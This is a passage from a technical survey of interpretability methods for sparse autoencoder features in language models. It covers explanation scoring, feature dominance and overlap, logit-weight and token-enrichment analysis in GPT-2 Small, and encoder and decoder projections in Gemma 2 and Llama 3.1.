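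Half of the passages in this test activate the feature. If only one passage in 1,000 did so in the corpus, the same scorer using the same explanation would find 80 of the 100 active passages among 100,000, but it would also wrongly pick out 9,990 inactive ones. Its precision would be under 1%. The 85% score therefore shows that the explanation is informative, but someone who used it to find the feature's activations in ordinary text would mostly find false alarms.

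Differences between detection and fuzzing scores can be useful. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Detection requires less precision about which token matters.

Detection and fuzzing both cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with the open model Llama 70B as scorer, costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. Simulation costs at least $3,600, or $18,700 if the scorer's token probabilities aren't available. They also had people rate 81 explanations on 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

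Paulo and colleagues also used these scores to measure the harm of basing explanations only on top examples. They tested explanations of more than 500 features on ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range. Explanations based only on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages than those based on the whole range, but their average scores were lower. Their accuracy also fell more steeply on weak activations, a difference that testing only on strong examples would have hidden. However, some explanations based on the whole range were too broad to mean much.

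Better explanations may not fully solve the problem of weak activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores features without written explanations, and accuracy still falls as activations weaken. Since this method has no explainer, the drop can't come from an explainer that saw only strong examples. Accuracy stays high throughout for the most interpretable fifth of features and drops more sharply for the others.

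### Predicting output tokens

The automated scores above concern only the text that activates a feature. Bricken and colleagues also tested whether an explanation predicts the feature's logit weights. They gave Claude the explanation it had already written and 100 tokens, half of them random and half ranked from about 10th to 60th among the feature's positive logit weights. Claude judged whether each token could plausibly come next after the feature had been active.

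Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing the answers to 48% of the questions and guessing the rest would also give 74%, and knowing 16% would give 58%. The explanations therefore carry information about the output, but much less than a full account would.

Claude had seen the feature's top ten tokens when it wrote the explanation, so the test does not purely measure prediction from input to output. The researchers held those ten tokens out of the test, but seeing them could still have shaped the explanation's wording and raised the score. The test can also understate an explanation's quality. The "pone" feature has only one large logit weight, for the full stop, so even a perfect explanation would do little better than chance on the tokens ranked 10th to 60th. Some of the missing 26% may therefore come from the test's design rather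 than from flaws in the explanations.

### Explanations that survive easy tests

A high detection score may also mean that the non-activating passages were too easy to rule out. Suppose a feature is active only on lines of Python code that import a library, and the explanation is "computer code". The scorer finds all 100 activating passages. If the 100 non-activating passages are random text, perhaps five of them contain code, and the accuracy is 97.5%. If they are all other kinds of code, the accuracy is 50%.

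*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) credits earlier work with formalising this "recall bias" and proposing counterexamples that test precision. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, which Liu and Deng cite, is also about refuting explanations. In the Python example, trying to refute the explanation would mean looking for code that does not activate the feature and narrowing the explanation until it excludes all of that code.

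Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had a language model agent propose competing hypotheses about a feature, write prompts to tell them apart, and revise its explanation after each round. On Google's Gemma 2 models, this produced better explanations than a single pass over activating examples.

Newly written text can also expose failures that passages from a corpus do not. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it activates on generated passages that should activate it. Eight features had explanation scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three may be false alarms, because the generated passages opened directly with the relevant text. The study also found features with low explanation scores that responded reliably to new text and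 looked interpretable on inspection. An individual feature's explanation score can therefore be too high or too low.

### Features that account for most of the activation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what researchers want features for. If someone explains a model's output by crediting each feature with a share of it, the explanation makes sense only if each feature stands for something definite. They call a suitable set of features an atomic interpretable unit basis, where "atomic" means that the explanation does not break the features down any further. They derive five criteria for it:

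- Each concept has only one feature (non-redundancy).
- Every concept has a feature (completeness).
- Each feature stands for only one concept (monosemanticity).
- No feature goes unused.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.

Explanation scores bear mainly on monosemanticity. A dictionary's score is usually a plain average over its features, which gives a feature that is hardly ever active the same weight as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang instead group features by dominance, their share of the total activation on an input:

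$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

averaged over inputs. Dominance is very uneven. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, out of thousands of features.

They also replaced the yes-or-no question, since it can't distinguish an explanation that gets the order of activation strengths right from one that reverses it. In their test, DAME, a model sees the explanation and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of that feature's own activation range, and must rank them by activation strength. Only a perfect ranking counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. They made 80 synthetic features and paired each correct explanation with a false one that swapped the contexts for middle and high activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. Predicting activations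 in fixed bins, as in simulation, did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang evaluated over 28,000 features sampled from more than 600 dictionaries. The most dominant quarter of features had a ranking accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap persisted when they matched features by how often they were active, asked for longer explanations or swapped the models that wrote and judged them.

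They describe this as hidden polysemanticity, which is a strong reading of 2.3 percentage points. The gap appeared in 65% of the dictionaries. It was 5.1 points for TopK autoencoders but absent for JumpReLU, where dominant features did very slightly better. A feature that stands for one concept could also rank badly because its strength varies for reasons that are hard to put into words. Better support comes from 210 small dictionaries trained on synthetic data with known concepts, where no language model was needed as a judge. There, too, the most dominant features were less likely to stay within a single concept.

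The formula for dominance measures a feature's activation, not its effect on the model's output. A dominant feature therefore may not be important to the model, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to its computation.

### Well-explained features that overlap

A feature's explanation score can't show whether the dictionary contains a near-copy of that feature. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many such pairs per feature as the average active feature.

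Some of these pairs have nearly the same effect on the output but are active in different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only seven. The researchers then added each decoder direction to the model at places where both features were normally off, and the logits changed in nearly the same way (cosine similarity 0.94). Each feature could have an accurate explanation of when it is active, but neither explanation would mention that the other feature has a similar effect.

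Another pair of features, from a Gemma 2 dictionary, is divided more arbitrarily. One feature is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's explanation is accurate by itself. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an expert spotted the problem only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

### A bad feature or a bad explanation

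Kim and colleagues built their tool for a more common problem. When an explanation scores badly, the feature may have no coherent pattern, in which case researchers need a better dictionary, or the explainer may have missed the pattern, in which case they need a better explainer.

The study covered all 16,384 features in a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating examples from across its activation range and explanations from three language models. Each explanation had scores for detection, fuzzing and embedding, a third test that compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages. Three experts inspected features, starting with those the tool recommended, and placed them in five categories. For each expert, a classifier trained on that expert's decisions then labelled the remaining features. The table gives the range across the experts.

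| Category | Meaning | Features, after automatic labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Explanations match the shared pattern | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
| Missed syntax | Explanations omit a pattern in the form of the words | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | Explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 243–731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

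All three experts attributed most failures to the features. These totals are rough because each expert chose the final category of only about 100 features by hand. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall within each category and weights all five categories equally. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels added by the classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

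A rule that used the tool's default thresholds and no human judgment recognised only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features. The rule did better on features that were well explained, finding 84% of them against 55% to 75% for the experts. Its overall macro-F1 of 0.36 was close to the individual experts' 0.37 to 0.41, so macro-F1 does not show that the rule and the experts tended to make opposite kinds of error.

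The rule may have failed partly because its threshold was lenient. It passed features with an average score of 0.35, although random guessing gives 0.5 on each test. The reference set is also one person's reading of the categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "noisy" may include features with several distinct meanings, or features that are easier to describe by their output (discussed in a later section). Even so, two of the experts largely ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgment as a result.

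### Ranking dictionaries by their scores

Explanation scores are usually defended on the grounds that someone choosing between two dictionaries needs only a reliable average, and errors on individual features may cancel out. The scores are practical to compute for thousands of features, and they agree moderately well with human ratings. They also reproduce the one large difference that blind rating established, between features and neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares average detection and fuzzing scores and favours transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single internal state. The transcoders' explanations scored higher on average and held up better on weak activations.

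Errors cancel only if they affect both dictionaries equally, and Zhang and Wang's results suggest that they don't. In the three less dominant quarters of features, TopK autoencoders had an average ranking accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 61.6% for the standard ReLU design that Bricken and colleagues used. In the most dominant quarter, ReLU was ahead, with 60.5% to TopK's 59.2%. The dictionaries also differed in sparsity and other settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. An average over all features would favour TopK, but someone who mainly wanted to interpret the dominant features would have reason to choose ReLU.

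Ranking dictionaries by average score also doesn't account for how many concepts they cover. A dictionary with 1,000 copies of one well-explained feature would rank above a dictionary with 1,000 different features that are slightly harder to explain. A high average isn't evidence of sophisticated computation in the language model either, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports surprisingly similar scores for trained models and models with random parameters.

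## The tokens that features promote in GPT-2 Small

Unlike most explanation scores, which depend on the text that activates a feature, logit weights require no text, so calculating them for a whole dictionary takes little compute. In March 2024, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin studied these weights in GPT-2 Small, an openly available OpenAI model with 12 layers. Their post, *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, is an early and informal study.

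The dictionary has 24,576 features and reads the residual stream just before layer 8. Four layers (8 through 11, counting from zero) come between these features and the logits, whereas the Arabic feature had no layers between it and the logits.

### What a feature page shows

Neuronpedia is a website with a public page for each feature in this dictionary. A page shows:

- passages that activate the feature
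- its density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active, measured on about 3 million tokens of web text
- the ten tokens with the highest logit weights and the ten with the lowest
- a histogram of all the logit weights
- short explanations written by language models

Ten promoted tokens are sometimes enough to suggest what a feature does. On Neuronpedia, one feature has the explanation "timestamps", and the tokens it promotes are mostly hyphens, dashes and similar symbols. It probably helps predict the dash in a range such as "9:00–10:00".

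Feature 4467 is harder to interpret. It promotes "nor", "facebook", "sorry", "subject" and "john", and suppresses " Clause", " Coalition" and " Labour". No topic connects these words. The promoted tokens appear in neither of the two automatic explanations, "paragraph separators that come in pairs" and "numerical values or dates within the text".

Bloom and Lin split the histogram by whether a token starts with a space and found that feature 4467 promotes the tokens that don't. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches the space before a word to the word itself, so " token" and "token" are separate entries in the vocabulary. The ten-token lists fit this finding but can't establish it, because capitalisation would explain them equally well. All ten promoted tokens are also lower-case, and all ten suppressed tokens start with a capital.

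The lists also cover only 20 of about 50,000 tokens, and a modest shift in the logits of thousands of tokens can change the model's predictions more than a large shift in a few. If tokens without a leading space have a combined probability of 20%, and a feature raises all their logits by 1, their combined probability rises to about 40%. If a single token has a probability of 0.01%, raising its logit by 1.3 increases that probability to only about 0.04%.

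### Three statistics for the shape of the logit weights

Nobody can inspect 24,576 histograms, so Bloom and Lin summarised each one with three statistics. Let $w_t$ be the feature's logit weight for token $t$, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\mu$ the mean weight. Then

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1V\sum_t (w_t-\mu)^2},\qquad \text{skewness}=\frac1V\sum_t\Big(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1V\sum_t\Big(\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4 .$$

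The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how spread out the weights are. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, where the promoted tokens are, and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values.

A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a feature also raises the logits of 100 of 50,000 tokens by ten standard deviations, the skewness becomes about 1.5 and the kurtosis about 17. If it lowers them instead, the skewness is about −1.5 and the kurtosis is still about 17.

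The idea came from work on neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used these statistics to find prediction neurons, which promote a small set of tokens, suppression neurons, which lower one, and partition neurons, which raise a large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Bloom and Lin describe three similar kinds of feature:

| Kind | Shape of the logit weights | Effect on tokens |
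|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High positive skewness, moderate standard deviation | Promotes a set, such as digits, all-capital tokens or one form of verb |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a set |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis; the clearest cases have two humps | Raises roughly half the vocabulary and lowers the rest, according to leading spaces and capitals |

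They also pick out features with very high kurtosis and a low standard deviation, which promote just a few tokens, such as closing brackets or closing quotation marks. In their summary, they count these as prediction features.

Suppression features are the least convincing of the three. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons have *high* kurtosis, so the same name refers to two different distribution shapes. Bloom and Lin also doubt that suppression and partition features are clearly separate, and some arithmetic supports them. By their count, 33,135 tokens start with a space, about 66% of the vocabulary. An idealised feature that raises the logit of every token without a leading space by one fixed amount, and lowers the logits of all the others by another, has a skewness of +0.67 and a kurtosis of about 1.5. Reversing the feature's effect changes the skewness to −0.67 and leaves the kurtosis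 the same. By the table's criteria, the original would be a partition feature and the reversed version would look like a suppression feature, although both distinguish the same two groups of tokens.

Bloom and Lin don't set exact thresholds or count the features of each kind, so their post doesn't establish how common each kind is. Later work on neurons shows how much such counts depend on the threshold. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) labels the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons. It sets the kurtosis threshold for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that no neuron falls into both groups.

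### Token set enrichment

Skewness can reveal that a feature promotes an unusual set of tokens, but it doesn't identify the set. For that, Bloom and Lin borrowed gene set enrichment analysis from biology. Biologists use it to test whether a known group of genes, such as those involved in insulin signalling, is concentrated near one end of a ranking. In token set enrichment, the ranking is the vocabulary in order of a feature's logit weights. The procedure has four steps:

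1. Compile a library of token sets, each of which is a hypothesis about what a feature might promote.
2. For every feature and every set, compute an enrichment score.
3. Plot the scores and look for outliers.
4. For each outlier, draw the histogram again with the set's tokens in a separate colour, and look for tokens that don't fit.

The enrichment score comes from a running sum that starts at the top of the ranking, increases at each token in the set and decreases at each token outside it. Bloom and Lin's appendix doesn't give the step sizes. *SomaModules* describes the unweighted form of the biological method, in which each token in the set adds 1 divided by the size of the set, and each other token subtracts 1 divided by the number of tokens outside it. The score is the sum's largest distance from zero, according to *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis*.

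Here is a made-up vocabulary of eight tokens, three of them in the set of "-ing" verbs:

| Rank | Token | In the set? | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | owning | yes | +1/3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | making | yes | +1/3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | sale | no | −1/5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | using | yes | +1/3 | **0.80** |
| 5 | the | no | −1/5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | blue | no | −1/5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | seven | no | −1/5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Paris | no | −1/5 | 0 |

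The score is 0.8. It would be 1 if the whole set came first. A weighted version makes each step up proportional to the size of the token's logit weight. If the three verbs had weights of 3, 2 and 1, their steps would be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the sum would peak at 0.83 on the second token.

A random ranking would give a peak of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time, because three tokens can occupy eight ranks in 56 ways and four of those give a peak that high. Real sets are far larger, so even slight enrichment is statistically significant. For a set of 1,873 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a random ranking would reach a peak of 0.05 only about once in 8,000 tries. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because similar tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors and so move up or down the ranking together, whatever the feature.

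Bloom and Lin labelled the three highest-scoring features for each set without testing for significance. They looked only at the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which probably excludes most suppression features. With five sets, that makes 25,000 comparisons, and about 1,250 of them would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Bloom and Lin acknowledge that anyone using the method at scale should correct for this.

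### What the scores found

Feature 89 had a high enrichment score for the set of 2,775 all-capital tokens. The ten tokens it promotes most, as listed on Neuronpedia, are " WA", " HI", " MI", " FL", " DE", " SC", " SEA", " FR", " ON" and " NET". Six of these are abbreviations of US states, and most have two letters, so someone who saw only this list could easily choose too narrow a label. The full histogram shows that the feature promotes many kinds of all-capital token. In the activating passages, Bloom and Lin found that the feature seemed to improve predictions before all-capital tokens of other lengths too. These passages support the broader label better than the enrichment score does, because they are real text.

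The highest score of all went to feature 5382, for "-ing" verbs. Its top ten, which Neuronpedia gives as " owning", " producing", " importing" and so on, are all of this kind, so here the list and the score agree. A standard part-of-speech tagger had compiled the set, and it had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String". The feature does not promote these tokens, so the apparent exceptions are errors in the set. (The automatic explanations of this feature mention technology and programming, but not verbs.)

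Feature 18006 scored highly for two sets, past-tense verbs and past participles. These are hard to separate because many English verbs use one form for both. A researcher would have to compare pairs such as "began" and "begun", or "saw" and "seen", to find out whether the feature favours one set. Bloom and Lin did not make this comparison. They treat the case as a warning about overlapping sets.

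Feature 2896 is the clearest example of a score that suggests the wrong label. Bloom and Lin compared the 300 most common American boys' names with the 300 most common girls' names, and this feature promoted the boys' names much more. Yet its top tokens include " Mr", " businessman", " preacher" and " rapper", and only a few names, such as " Theodore". On Neuronpedia, the tokens it suppresses most include " girls", " sisters", " females" and " moms". In the activating passages, it often responds to punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature is related to gender, but "boys' names" describes only part of what it promotes. Its skewness is also not negative, so the shape statistics would not have drawn attention to the words it suppresses.

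### What logit weights leave out

The same search found feature 18206, which promotes girls' names, including some outside the top 300. It is also active on girls' names, especially on the second part of a name that the tokeniser splits, such as the "ole" in "Carole". The feature may therefore register the name that has just appeared rather than predict another one.

Logit weights can't show whether a GPT-2 feature promotes a token or only records that it is the current one, because the model has tied embeddings. It uses the same vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ to read in token $t$ and to score it as a possible next token. If a feature's decoder direction were exactly $\mathbf{e}_t$, its logit weight for $t$ would be $\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$, which is always positive and usually large. A feature that only recorded the current token would therefore seem to promote it. This is a concern for these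 dictionaries because *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many features in dictionaries of the same family mostly correspond to simple input statistics.

Logit weights also show only a feature's direct effect, as Bloom and Lin point out, and a feature may instead help predict tokens further ahead. For example, Neuronpedia explains a feature in a middle layer of Gemma 2 as "terms related to skewness in data distributions", but the tokens it promotes include " skewers", " Harwood" and " GetEnumerator". The feature may act mainly through later layers, or its weights on these tokens may be interference weights, and the list of tokens isn't enough to tell which.

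### Learning the token groups from the unembedding

Enrichment can find only the sets that someone has thought to include. Bloom and Lin suggested a way round this, which was to take the sets from a dictionary trained on the model's token embeddings. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, do something similar with the unembedding. They train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that score the tokens, so that each token's vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ becomes a sum of a few shared directions:

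$$\mathbf{u}_t=\mathbf{m}+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,\mathbf{g}_i+\mathbf{r}_t .$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the average vector, $\mathbf{g}_i$ is a learned direction, $z_{t,i}$ is how much token $t$ uses that direction, and $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the remaining error. The tokens that use a direction most form a group. For example, one group contains words for defects and flaws, and another contains "crash", "bug" and "panic". In the main version, each token can use up to 256 directions from a dictionary, which has 65,536 directions for Qwen3.5-2B.

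The difference between two tokens' logits then splits into one contribution per direction. For an internal state $\mathbf{h}$, after the final normalisation,

$$\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_A-\mathbf{u}_B)=\sum_i (z_{A,i}-z_{B,i})\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)+\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_A-\mathbf{r}_B).$$

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The learned directions contribute 20.43 to this difference and the error contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from groups about software defects. The formula also works with a feature's decoder direction in place of $\mathbf{h}$, which would break down the feature's logit weights, but He and colleagues tested it on internal states.

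They checked 8,009 logit differences across six models. Depending on the model, the reconstruction favoured the right token with an error below 50% in 72% to 81% of cases, 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best simpler method. It was least reliable when the two tokens were nearly tied. In a stricter test, they replaced the whole unembedding with its reconstruction. The top token stayed the same 90% of the time in Qwen3.5-9B, but only 33% of the time in one small Gemma 4 model.

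The groups can also separate the senses of a word, which a list of tokens cannot do. He and colleagues took 20 ambiguous words and chose the eight directions that best marked each sense in a set of training sentences. In new sentences, those directions identified the right sense 90% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

The learned groups aren't unique. When He and colleagues trained three dictionaries from different random starts, the third recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens on which the other two agreed. But the full groups in the same comparison shared only about a fifth to a quarter of their combined tokens. Someone must still interpret the groups. Of 99 labels that one of the researchers checked, 14 described the form of the tokens, such as single capital letters or a leading space, so the distinctions that define partition features also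 appear in these groups.

He and colleagues also used the groups to compare fitted lenses, which estimate from sample text how later layers will transform an internal state before it reaches the unembedding. In Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English and one fitted on Chinese gave different top tokens for the same state on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10%. In one case from a Qwen model, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London, but the same learned direction contributed most to both scores. The top tokens shared their main direction in this way in about 60% of the Ministral disagreements and 44% of those in Qwen, so the model's state may promote the same group of meanings even when two lists of top tokens don't overlap.

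## Encoder and decoder directions read separately in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Bloom and Lin read only the decoder directions of GPT-2's features. In a model with tied embeddings, this method can't distinguish a feature that promotes a token from one that records it. Liu and Deng also read the encoder directions and compared models with and without tied embeddings. They used public dictionaries for three open models: the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, which have tied embeddings, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which does not.

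### Why a feature needs two directions

Suppose two features have the decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=(0.8,0.6)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The internal state is $\mathbf{x}=f_1\mathbf{d}_1+f_2\mathbf{d}_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the features' activations. If an autoencoder used $\mathbf{d}_1$ to detect the first feature, it would compute $\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}=f_1+0.8f_2$, so it would register the first feature whenever the second was active.

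The direction $\mathbf{e}_1=(1,-1.33)$ avoids this. Its dot product is 1 with $\mathbf{d}_1$ and 0 with $\mathbf{d}_2$, so it returns exactly $f_1$. It would be a bad decoder direction, though, because the feature adds a multiple of $(1,0)$ to the state. The best encoder and decoder directions for this feature have a cosine similarity of only 0.6.

In practice, a dictionary has more features than dimensions, so no encoder direction can be perpendicular to every other feature's decoder direction. It can tilt away from the features most often confused with its own, as Bricken and colleagues saw with base64, and the encoder's bias can remove some of the weak interference that remains. A difference between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is therefore normal and doesn't mean that training failed.

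Neel Nanda replicated the one-layer study in 2023 and found a median cosine similarity of about 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, excluding features that were almost never active. Liu and Deng found a higher average in Gemma 2 9B, about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. Llama's averages were well below Gemma's. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to angles of 60 and about 37 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. Nanda's dictionary was trained on feedforward neuron activations and the later ones on the residual stream, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.8 may have little to do with the language models.

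### The two projections

For a feature with encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, Liu and Deng compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{input scores}=\mathbf{e}_i W_E^{\top},\qquad \text{output scores}=\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,W_U .$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one row per token. A token's input score is high when its embedding points along the encoder direction, so its presence in the input should help activate the feature. The output scores are logit weights computed after applying the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction.

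Both calculations skip the layers in between. The input scores are therefore reliable only if the internal state still contains the token's embedding in recognisable form, which becomes less likely with each layer.

With tied embeddings, $W_E^{\top}$ and $W_U$ are the same matrix, so the two lists of tokens can differ only because of the normalisation or because $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ differ. With untied embeddings, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors may be unrelated, so a feature could have a clear list on one side and an incoherent one on the other.

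### Three tests of a token list

Liu and Deng wanted to count the features with a coherent list without having a person or a language model read each one. They compared 23 candidate measures and kept three that were only moderately correlated, and a feature has to pass all three. The table shows the cutoffs for decoder directions in Gemma 2 9B and the values for one feature from layer 27, whose top tokens include " freezer", " ice", " coldest" and " frozen".

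| Test | What it measures | Cutoff | The "cold" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling similarity | Average similarity in spelling between pairs of the top 10 tokens | at least 0.195 | 0.315 |
| Embedding similarity | Average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top 10 tokens | at least 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Entropy | How evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens | at most 0.550 | 0.084 |

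Spelling similarity is based on Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. For a pair of tokens $s$ and $t$ it is

$$1-\frac{\text{edits}(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)},$$

where $|s|$ is the number of characters in $s$. "Cold" becomes "coldest" with three edits, and the longer word has seven letters, so their similarity is $1-3/7=0.57$. The cutoffs are lenient. If a leading space counts as a character, ten unrelated five-letter words that all start with one would average at least 0.17, which is above the cutoffs for Gemma 2 2B (0.157) and Llama (0.154). The embedding test has to reject lists like that.

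For the entropy test, Liu and Deng apply softmax to the top 100 scores, giving proportions $p_1,\dots,p_{100}$, and compute $-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has the whole share and 4.605 if all 100 have equal shares. Two tokens with shares of 76% and 24% would give 0.55, the cutoff for Gemma. This cutoff is so strict that a feature that raised ten forms of the word "cold" equally, and nothing else, would fail with an entropy of about 2.3. Bloom and Lin's features for all-capital tokens or for tokens without a leading space would also fail. A feature can therefore fail the joint test and still have a describable effect on the output.

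On the encoder side, the entropy test's cutoffs are 4.6048 and 4.6050 for the Gemma models and 4.598 for Llama, which are almost the maximum. A typical feature's raw input scores are so close together that softmax gives them nearly equal weights. For scores this close, entropy falls below its maximum by about half their variance, so the Gemma cutoffs only require the top 100 scores to have a standard deviation of about 0.02 to 0.03. The test still ranks features, but it doesn't pick out those tied to a single token.

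### Where the cutoffs come from

The measures have no natural gap between good and bad features. Liu and Deng set each decoder cutoff at the measure's median in one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, and used it for all the other layers. They set the encoder cutoffs the same way, using an early layer.

This choice largely determines how many features pass. In the calibration layer, half the features pass each test by construction. If the tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would. The average over all layers of Gemma 2 came out between those figures, at 24.0% for the 2B model and 25.6% for the 9B model. Moving all the cutoffs to the laxer or stricter quartile changes the result a great deal:

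| Cutoffs | Gemma 2 2B, decoder | Gemma 2 9B, decoder | Llama 3.1, decoder | Gemma 2 2B, encoder | Gemma 2 9B, encoder | Llama 3.1, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax quartile | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 12.5% |
| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| Strict quartile | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

So "a quarter of Gemma's features are semantic" is meaningful only alongside the strictness of the test. The pattern over depth depends much less on strictness. When layers were ranked by pass rate and by median, the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95 for decoder directions at every strictness tested, though it fell as low as 0.72 for encoder directions.

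Liu and Deng also checked the tests against a language model's judgments. For each model and direction, they took 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three from each of eight layers. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. The average Cohen's kappa between its answers and the test results was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement here is 50%, so the two agreed on about 91% of features.

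The agreement is strong, but the sample left out every feature that passed one or two tests, and these are probably the hardest to classify. Even among the clear failures on the decoder side of Gemma 2 9B, the judge found 14% of the lists coherent.

### Early and late features in Llama

In both Gemma models, the decoder pass rate is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. The encoder pass rate follows a similar U-shape. In Llama, the decoder pass rate instead starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer, while the encoder pass rate starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. Around layer 11 of 32, where the two curves cross, fewer than 1% of features pass with either direction.

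Liu and Deng conclude that early features specialise in recognising input tokens and late features in predicting output tokens. The left arm of Gemma's U would then be a side effect of tied embeddings, which make a feature that only records a token seem to promote it. In Llama, such a feature matches the embedding but not the unembedding, so reading the decoder direction does not detect it. If this is right, many of the 24% to 26% of Gemma features that pass on the decoder side would look like token recorders in an untied model.

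Of the three models, only Llama 3.1 has untied embeddings, and its dictionaries differ from Gemma's in other ways, including size (32,768 features against 16,384 for Gemma 2 9B). Comparing two models that differ only in tying would test the explanation better. Still, the explanation follows from how the projections work, and it predicts the split seen in Llama.

### Checking the decoder reading by ablation

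Liu and Deng then tested whether passing features affect the logits of the tokens on their lists when the model runs. They sampled 100 features that passed on the decoder side from each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most, ending at the token where the activation peaks, and recorded how much ablating the feature changed the logit of its top token.

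For comparison, they ablated a feature that failed all three tests. It came from the same layer, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction whose length was within 5% of the passing feature's. The passing feature changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. Effects were largest near the output, with a median of 7.1 in layer 40 of Gemma and 4.6 in layer 30 of Llama. These are total effects, so they show that the decoder reading identifies a token that the feature influences.

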